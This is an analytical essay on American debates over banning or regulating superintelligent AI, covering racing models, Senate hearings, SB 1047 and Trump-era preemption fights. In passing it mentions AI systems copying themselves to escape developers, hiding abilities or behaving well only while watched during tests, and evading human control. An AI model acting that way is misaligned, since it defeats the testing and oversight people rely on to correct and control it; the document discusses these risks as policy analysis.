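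The third argument against building superintelligence is that it would give a private company too much power. Its owner could outcompete every other business and perhaps overpower a government. Opponents argue that governments should therefore stop the handful of companies close to the frontier. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the bill's targets "AI oligarchs". Ball shares some of this worry, and spoke to Wiblin about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies became worth $50 trillion.

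But a ban could also concentrate power. If only an approved group may study superintelligence, Ball says, the result is "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel". Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Both objections apply mainly to bans with exemptions, whereas the summary by Sanders and Casar describes a ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence.

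The arguments about power and control also conflict. If nobody can control a superintelligence, owning one gives a company no power. Someone unsure how things would turn out can reasonably worry about both, but a breakthrough in control would ease the worry about losing control while adding to the worry about who holds power.

### The case for building

Bostrom has developed the argument from medicine most fully. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want, could probably cure both. People alive today would therefore live longer on average if somebody built superintelligence, unless it were extremely likely to kill them.

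He puts numbers on "extremely". An average person now has about 40 years left. With a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death each year, that person could expect about 1,400. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If people could expect 60 years instead, the same calculation would tolerate a risk of only a third.

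In Bostrom's models, if safety improves with time, the best choice is often to wait for months or a few years rather than rush. He thinks the wait would be most useful after a capable system exists but before anyone fully deploys it. Others stress growth more than health. Trump told the United Nations that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", Common Dreams reported, and Ball hopes for a century of scientific progress in a decade or less.

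The strongest objection is that Bostrom counts only people now alive, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation. He deliberately left future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and according to an introductory note in the online version, the paper omits "other important factors". His own earlier work, which did count future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, fears that the race to build superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he still calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

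Tegmark makes a different objection, that medicine may not need superintelligence. Narrower tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already help biologists, and he would let companies keep building them. Bostrom partly agrees, saying that if effective treatments for ageing could be developed without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay and a much longer one could be best.

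One argument against a ban is that enforcing it could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. A ban fails if anyone can get round it, and as chips and training methods improve, more people could do so each year. Governments would have to watch more and more people, and a state able to watch so closely would be dangerous in itself. Bostrom lists this risk among many ways a pause could go wrong. He also fears that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers would advance dangerously fast once it ended.

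Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, restrictions "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly". They want to ban research into more efficient algorithms for that reason, though this would mean policing what scientists work on and publish. Supporters of a ban can answer that training a frontier model still takes a very large data centre, and that governments can inspect those without searching anybody's home. A ban would then be least intrusive if governments adopted it early, but they would also have less evidence at that point that they need it.

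Some opponents of regulation expect strict safety rules to protect today's leading firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from competitors. Compliance costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and large companies have more staff to help regulators write the rules. David Sacks makes a version of this argument when he accuses the leading companies of wanting a cartel. Ball adds that requiring approval in advance locks in officials' assumptions about the technology, and those assumptions may soon be wrong.

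This argument works better against licensing than against a ban. A rule that applies only at the frontier spares most start-ups, and a ban on superintelligence would most hurt the companies closest to building it. Tegmark also defends licensing, by comparing AI companies with drug companies. He estimates that leading AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety and that drug companies spend far more, because the first to get a drug through trials makes a great deal of money. But few small firms can afford to take a drug through its final trials alone, which supports his opponents' case.

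### What if superintelligence is not near?

Sceptics reject the premise, which both sides usually share, that AI will transform the world quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the change will take decades, as it did with electricity, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. On this view, debating whether to build superintelligence distracts from ordinary problems. It also flatters the companies, as critics said of the warnings in 2023.

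Tegmark and Ball both accept that there is hype. Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg used "superintelligence" almost as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. Ball suggested that Sam Altman might also be stretching the word when he predicted superintelligence within three years.

However, a technology can be hyped and still be close, and confident predictions of slow progress have often been wrong. Tegmark recalled that six years earlier, most professors he knew had thought human-level command of language was decades off. Ball, who has no wish to help the case for a ban, expected a system by about 2030 that could largely solve mathematics and program better than any person. Even if the sceptics are right that superintelligence is far off, that gives no one much reason to hurry, because a ban would sacrifice little for now and no rival would be about to win a race to build it.

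### Would a rival build it anyway?

The remaining argument for building superintelligence is that if one country stops alone, a rival will carry on. The rival's system would be just as dangerous, and if it worked, the rival would dominate. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited the head of Alibaba, who had announced a route to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote Pethokoukis as a typical critic of a ban.

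A calculation with illustrative numbers helps show when this argument works. Suppose a country, Home, has one rival. Home values its own safe victory at 1, the rival's safe victory at 0.3, a world where nobody builds at 0.8, and catastrophe at 0. The probability of catastrophe is 0.25 whoever builds. If Home stops alone, the rival builds with probability 0.9. For simplicity, assume Home always wins the race if it builds.

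- Building is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.
- Stopping alone is worth 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.3) + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.28.
- A joint halt that each side can verify is worth 0.8.

Stopping alone is by far the worst choice, as Pethokoukis would expect, but a joint halt is slightly better than building. These results depend on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Build | Stop alone | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|
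| None | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Catastrophe has probability 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Catastrophe has probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Catastrophe has probability 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| The rival's safe victory is worth 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Nobody building is worth 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the original values, the joint halt beats building only if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2, which is 1 minus the value of a world where nobody builds. Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from the same formula, because 40 years is about 3 per cent of 1,400. If Home doesn't mind which side wins, as long as it wins safely, stopping alone is about as good as building. If catastrophe is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, stopping alone beats building, but only because the rival then has a one in ten chance of holding back too.

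By the same calculation, Home does better by honouring an agreement to halt than by building only if the chance that the rival secretly builds is below about 9 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe were 0.5 instead of 0.25, Home could accept a chance of cheating as high as 46 per cent. So the inspections can be less reliable if superintelligence is more dangerous.

The assumption that Home always wins favours building. If each side had an even chance of winning a race, building would be worth only 0.75 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.49. The joint halt would then be better even if there were no risk of catastrophe. So the prospect of a rival is a good reason not to stop alone, but not a good reason to refuse a treaty. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence domestically and direct the government to seek international agreements, but the talks could fail.

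Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the racing argument even on grounds of national self-interest. The argument assumes that the race has a definite finish and that winning it gives a decisive advantage. A race to higher GDP, by contrast, has no finish. If the winner's lead were small or brief, the rival's victory would be worth more than 0.3 to Home, so Home would have less reason to hurry.

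### How racing changes the danger

The example fixes the probability of catastrophe in advance, but in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it depends on how the competing teams behave. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and avoids disaster with probability equal to its s.

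A team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The value of 0.3 for a rival's success in the example therefore means an enmity of 0.7. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that disaster is equally bad for every firm in this model, so no firm can escape a disaster caused by a rival's carelessness.

Armstrong and his colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), where μ is the range of possible abilities, or complete safety if that exceeds 1. When μ is 1, the largest possible gap in ability gives as much advantage as dropping every precaution.

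With two teams, an enmity of 0.7 and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of about 0.71, so the risk of disaster is 29 per cent. With five teams, the risk rises to 71 per cent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.3, it falls to zero. These figures come from a simple model and are not forecasts, but they show how rivalry alone can make a project dangerous.

Surprisingly, more information can also increase the risk in the model. If the same two teams, at an enmity of 0.7, know exactly how capable they both are, the risk rises from 29 to 54 per cent, because a leader with a close competitor cuts precautions to stay ahead. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secretive developers make public debate about the risks harder, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The 2026 paper also cites a 2020 survey that counted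 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many groups can build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams cannot all decline to build. People can therefore use it to make a race safer, by reducing enmity or merging teams, but not to judge whether a halt would be better. Combining it with the Home example suggests that the answer depends on relations between the rivals. At a risk of 29 per cent, building is worth 0.71, which is less than the joint halt. If friendlier relations removed the risk, building would be better.

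Roussel and colleagues' model allows states to pause and catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in the model. For two evenly matched states in the most hostile case they plot, their formulas imply that each has a reason to keep to a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if catastrophe were nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. Between those values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

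The paper has not passed peer review, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Its "pause" is also milder than a ban, because one side still eventually wins safely. The mathematics still refutes the claim that racing must always be in a country's interest.

### Can a law forbid something nobody can measure?

Ball objects to a ban mainly because legislators would have to define superintelligence. He imagines a system that has solved the great open problems of mathematics and that reasons about law and writes code better than any person. Such a system seems to him both superintelligent and harmless. He predicts that a ban would in practice allow GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because the higher number sounded frightening.

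Tegmark replies that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could require the maker of any powerful system to convince independent experts that the system would not, for example, help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government. Nobody could yet show that for a superintelligence, so nobody could sell one. His example is thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Regulators only had to demand trials, without predicting that particular harm. Tegmark said that thalidomide injured over 100,000 American babies, but that figure is far too high. The true history supports his argument better than his version does, because the American regulator had refused to approve the drug and most of the roughly 10,000 victims worldwide were born elsewhere.

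Ball answered that no company can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check positive facts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. AI has few standards of that kind. He said he would accept a requirement if someone could turn it into a test with a clear pass mark, though he thought companies would probably run such a test without a law.

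A vague standard is tolerable in a licensing system, because the regulator gives an answer before the company acts, but much less so in criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences. Their definition has changed from systems that "match or exceed" human performance to systems that exceed it, a difference that could determine whether someone has committed a crime.

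Legislators can instead limit the computing power that developers use in training, or forbid models that show certain abilities in tests.

| | Computing power | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | What goes into training | What the model can do |
| When the developer knows | Before training | After building at least part of the model |
| What an inspector can check | Chips, electricity use and running time | Test results, if the tests are thorough and honest |
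| How it can miss a danger | Better methods get more ability from the same computing power | Testers overlook an ability, or the model hides it |
| What it can wrongly catch | A large but harmless model | A model with a high score on a poorly chosen test |

Computing power is easier to verify, and Bostrom suggests that inspectors could confirm during a pause that each side's largest AI centres were idle. But a fixed limit on computing power would become outdated as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 in a little over three years. The o1 model that changed Ball's mind also gained much of its ability from reasoning for longer when it answered, and a limit on training would not count the computing power used for that.

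Tests measure what legislators care about, but someone has to build a dangerous system before anyone can test it. The testing can also go wrong, as it did at OpenAI in July. Passing the tests would be weak evidence of safety if the system were clever enough to behave well only while people watched.

The two measures work better together. A law could use a computing threshold to determine which developers must notify the government and submit to inspection, and tests during training to determine whether they may continue. The European Union's AI Act already takes a similar approach, presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks while letting officials designate others. A law combining the two measures could stop developers some way short of superintelligence without defining exactly where it begins. It would also stop some harmless systems, and whether that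 is acceptable depends on how much harm the dangerous ones would do.

### Which disputes are about facts?

Several of these disagreements are factual, though nobody can settle them yet. They include how likely a catastrophe is, whether China would stop if America did, whether inspectors would catch cheating, and how far medicine can advance with narrower tools. Evidence could change people's minds about any of them. For example, a reliable way to control superintelligent AI would weaken Tegmark's case for waiting, and a successful trial of inspections would weaken the argument that a treaty is impossible.

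Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people could both put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent, yet one could favour building superintelligent AI to save the sick while the other opposed it to protect future generations. They might also disagree about how much surveillance is tolerable, or whether a company may impose even a small risk of death on people who never agreed to it. How bad a rival's victory would be is partly a factual question about what the rival would do with its power, and partly a question of how much one minds living under it.

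Legislators must also decide who bears the burden of proof while the facts are still in doubt, which is mostly a question of values. Tegmark would require companies to show that a system is safe before they release it, while Ball would require those who want to restrict a system to show concretely how it could do harm.

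## Why did the parties cooperate on AI in 2023 and 2024, and where did they first part?

Licensing for the most powerful AI models, which Tegmark defended against Ball in 2025, already had supporters in both parties in 2023. On 16 May 2023, between the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened the hearing by playing a short speech that ChatGPT had written, in a voice that software had cloned from his own.

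Altman told the senators he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also wanted outside audits and safety tests before release, for example of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, agreed with him about the agency. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Graham compared AI to nuclear power stations, which nobody may build without a licence. When an IBM executive said existing regulators were enough, Graham told her he couldn't understand how she could say that.

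So a Republican was pressing a company to accept more regulation than it wanted. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

The senators disagreed, but not along party lines. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected companies to capture any agency Congress set up to oversee them, and preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that an agency without enough money and scientists would be no match for the companies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, worried that Congress would regulate AI without understanding it, and that somebody might use AI "to kill all of us".

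Several senators from both parties thought Congress had acted too late on social media and had been wrong to shield platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

### Frameworks, forums and a roadmap

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. Companies building general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To get one, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The summary from Blumenthal's office also includes conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff and a right for injured people to sue, which look like answers to Hawley's objections in May.

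The proposal was strict, since GPT-4 was already on sale. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, still called it "a strong and positive step", according to *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a paper by the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for such laws. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). But he and Hawley did not introduce their bill on evaluating the most advanced models until September 2025. Developers who released a model without taking part in the evaluations would pay $1 million a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

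In the spring of 2024, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran published a narrower framework with the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. Under it, a federal body would require only the developers of the very largest models to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, according to a release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

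Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran a much broader effort through a working group with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the autumn of 2023 the four held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang came to the first, along with the heads of the main American union federation and the Writers Guild. Tegmark and Marc Andreessen took part in the second, the same month Andreessen published his manifesto against slowing down. The senators moderated, so nobody had to settle whether AI development should slow down.

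The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. The senators asked Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year, a figure they took from a national security commission. The roadmap clearly gives this as an annual figure, although AP later described it as a three-year total.

The requests for regulation were much vaguer. Blumenthal and Hawley would have required tests before release, whereas the working group asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when such tests might be necessary. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the roadmap proposed no specific legislation, and IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most of the reactions collected in Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly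 Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024) were critical. AP says there was "little follow up".

House leaders appointed their own task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in 2024. At the end of the year it released a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members put their names to the recommendations. He remembered the work as "a really fun experience".

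### Why cooperation cost so little

Almost none of this required a vote. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, so a law needed support from both parties, and leaders had little reason to force a vote on a bill that would divide them. The day after the roadmap came out, Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024) called comprehensive legislation unlikely in that Congress. Republicans therefore never had to choose between Graham's licensing agency and Hawley's lawsuits, and both could remain Republican ideas.

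Agreement in committee can also be a poor guide to what Congress will pass. At the 2023 hearing, Durbin said his committee had just unanimously approved four bills against the online abuse of children. Three years later, AP reported that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled. Congress did pass some narrow measures, including the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed it 409 to 2, but few legislators wanted to defend people who publish such images, and the Act did not regulate frontier models.

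Voters gave politicians little reason to pick a side on AI. Many Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but in 2024 hardly any named it as the country's most important problem, and immigration and prices were much more prominent. So a senator who called for AI licensing would probably have won or lost few votes.

Neither party had yet sided with or against the AI industry. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat who entered the House in 2023, told NOTUS that members then saw technology companies as relatively helpful. The companies were asking for rules themselves, which made it easy for Republicans to support regulation without seeming hostile to business, and for Democrats to work with executives they would later attack. Musk and Andreessen did not endorse Trump until July 2024.

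The cooperation may still have been sincere. Graham and Hawley said things in public that many in their party would later dislike, and Hawley kept saying them. But the evidence from 2023 and 2024 can't show how many colleagues would have joined them in supporting a strict bill if one had reached the floor.

### Biden's order and the Republican platform

The first clear party split was over an executive order on AI that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order placed duties on developers without waiting for Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

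Under the order, a company training or planning to train a sufficiently powerful model had to tell the government. It also had to describe how it protected the training process and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Until officials wrote a better definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the general threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

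The order did not require a licence, and a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model. On this point Biden asked for less than Graham had suggested in May. But dozens of pages of the order covered other subjects, including discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

At a rally in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise and said the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing Ideas" on the technology. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

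The platform's wording suggests two objections, one about growth and one about culture. Some Republicans also argued that Biden had stretched a defence law to regulate ordinary business. On culture, many Republicans believed that Democrats had pushed social media companies to suppress conservative views, and they saw rules about bias in AI as another attempt to do this. The two parties' shared regret about social media had hidden a disagreement. Democrats such as Amy Klobuchar wanted companies to stop false information about elections, while many Republicans worried about who would decide what was false.

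The platform did not mention superintelligence. It placed AI in a short passage on innovation, next to cryptocurrency and space, and Republicans did not have to explain whether the duty to report red-team results was a "leftwing idea". The passage is good evidence that party leaders had taken a side on Biden's order, but weak evidence of what Republicans thought about dangerous models. Still, it gave Republican politicians a signal from their leaders that bipartisan forums had not. Trump repealed the order, as promised, on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

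### California's Democrats argue with one another

While Congress held forums, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote a bill that would have forced a choice. His SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire outside auditors to check that they did;
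- protect the model against theft and keep the ability to shut it down completely;
- assess whether it could cause "critical harm", and not release it if the risk was unreasonable;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

"Critical harm" meant disasters such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules, and employees who reported dangers would have had legal protection.

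Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the actors' union and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener then dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk also backed the bill, which put him and Andreessen, two of Trump's best-known supporters in the technology industry, on opposite sides.

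The main political fight was among Democrats, who controlled both houses of the legislature and the governor's office. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, represented the same city as Wiener and called his bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Yet according to Magaziner, she had told him around the time he arrived in Congress that AI was the most important issue its members would face. Eight other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Critics argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing models for others to build on, and that Congress should set such rules. Congress was not close to setting any at the time.

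The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so a large model doing basic tasks would face strict standards while a smaller one making decisions about patients or electricity supplies might face none.

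His first point supports adding rules for small models more than it supports having none for large ones. Wiener complained that the veto left the most powerful developers without binding restrictions. Newsom also stressed that California was home to most of the world's leading AI companies. It is hard to tell how much their opposition influenced him. A year later he signed a narrower bill from Wiener, which mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

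### How much of this was about superintelligence?

Very little of the cooperation was about superintelligence. At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sitting next to Altman, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had not said what it was. Pressed again, Altman said he feared that the industry would do "significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction.

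The other senators mostly asked about current products. Marsha Blackburn asked who owned a song that imitated Garth Brooks. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT where to vote if a polling place had long queues, and it gave an invented address. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023) also highlighted elections, consumer privacy and companies' liability. Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman said he thought it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks.

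Hawley asked the witnesses whether they would join the call for a six-month pause. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length, and the IBM executive doubted that a pause was practical. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, said he would focus on holding back releases. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said there was "no way to stop this moving forward".

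The written proposals came closer to the subject, though usually in a few lines.

| Proposal | Mostly about | Closest point to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Licences, liability, deepfakes, children | Licences for the most sophisticated general models |
| Biden's order | Security tests, discrimination, privacy, workers | Counted evading human control among the dangers of the models it covered |
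| Senate roadmap | Research money, jobs, bias, elections, defence | Asked committees to define AGI and assess how likely and how risky it was |
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic harm from very large models | Covered serious harm by a model acting with little human oversight, and required a means of shutdown |

Even SB 1047 would have let a company build superintelligence if it took the required precautions. Three of the four proposals were guardrails, and the roadmap suggested how to design some. Nobody in either party's leadership was proposing a ban, so the parties did not split over one.

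Concern about extreme risks could count against a proposal. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed SB 1047 partly because she thought it focused on hypothetical threats to human existence and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Newsom signed several bills on election deepfakes and the digital copying of performers in the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

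## Why did Republican leaders back fast development, and who in the party objects?

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so developers no longer had to send the government the results of their red-team tests. Three days later he signed an order titled Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence, which made it federal policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance" and to develop systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's officials have since cited one of those two aims to defend most of their AI policy.

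### Dominance, growth and bias

Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest early account of the policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill a young industry just as it was taking off. He also told governments to be suspicious when a very large company asks for safety rules, because they may mainly protect it from competitors. David Sacks made the same charge against OpenAI and Anthropic nineteen months later.

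The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), followed on 23 July 2025. In his opening statement, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials proposed to build data centres faster, sell American AI abroad and steer some federal money away from states whose AI rules they considered burdensome. They also recommended research into how to understand and control AI systems, and government tests of frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. So they took some severe risks seriously, but wanted to manage them through research and testing while development went ahead at full speed.

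Republicans in Congress mostly treated the plan as a starting point for legislation. A House Science Committee subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to examine the plan and "promote U.S. innovation and leadership", according to the charter for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The only witness was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

Republican leaders most often cite China as the reason to move fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to the Los Angeles Times. This is an argument against the United States stopping alone, and it does not rule out a treaty that includes China.

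Economic growth would be a reason to build quickly even without a foreign rival. Trump told reporters that AI was "far bigger than the internet", according to Business Today. Growth also helps explain why the administration dislikes state laws. A company that sells one model across the country may have to adapt it to the strictest state's rules, so legislators in California or Colorado can raise costs for customers in Texas.

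The third reason is that many Republicans see existing AI rules as partisan. Biden's executive order combined security tests with provisions on discrimination and workers' rights, and Trump repealed the whole order. One of the three orders that accompanied the Action Plan required federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality" first, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

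A legislator could object to rules on bias and still want developers to test for bioweapons. Republicans could have kept Biden's security tests and dropped the rest, but Trump did not, and for the next sixteen months he issued no order asking developers for anything similar. His administration did not oppose every government demand on AI companies, however. Under its order on neutrality, officials decide which models are neutral enough to buy. This gives them some influence over the models' output, though a company can avoid it by not selling to the government.

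### Ten years without state laws

State legislatures had begun to pass AI laws while Congress held forums. In May 2025 House Republicans tried to stop the states by adding a clause to Trump's main budget bill. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law specifically regulating AI, though general laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. The clause set no federal standard to replace the state laws, so developers could have gone a decade with very few rules written for AI.

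The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. She warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

Senate Republicans then had to fit the ban on state AI laws into the rules for budget bills. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority if each part of it is mainly about money. The ban was not obviously about money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, made it a condition of federal broadband grants. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have to agree not to regulate AI. The Senate official who rules on such questions accepted that version.

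In late June, seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the clause, as forty attorneys general from both parties had already done. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the governors.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a particular reason to object, because her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the block to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics feared that companies would use that phrase to challenge them. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and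 privacy.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the clause. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz voted to strike his own provision.

Some of the Republicans who had fought the clause thought that Washington should not override the states, while others wanted to keep particular laws on children or artists. Many distrusted technology companies and saw no reason to give them ten years of protection for nothing in return. Greene's remark about AI's future abilities came closest to a worry about superintelligence, but few of her colleagues made that argument.

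The 99 votes to remove the clause overstate how many Republicans opposed preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats were united against the clause, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn abandoned the deal, its supporters could no longer win. They had little to gain by voting against their own governors and child-safety groups, and they wanted to finish the budget bill by 4 July. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would not block state laws without offering anything in return, but weak evidence of how they would vote on preemption paired with a federal standard.

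### Orders in place of a law

In the autumn of 2025, Republican leaders considered another route to preemption, adding it to the annual defence bill. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech". The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

A president cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump used the order to press states to drop their AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most onerous, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states on that list. The order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers. A state can still keep its law if the courts uphold it and the state is willing to give up the money.

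Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave states free to protect children, make decisions about data centres and set rules for the AI their governments buy. Those exemptions addressed several of the complaints that had defeated the 2025 clause.

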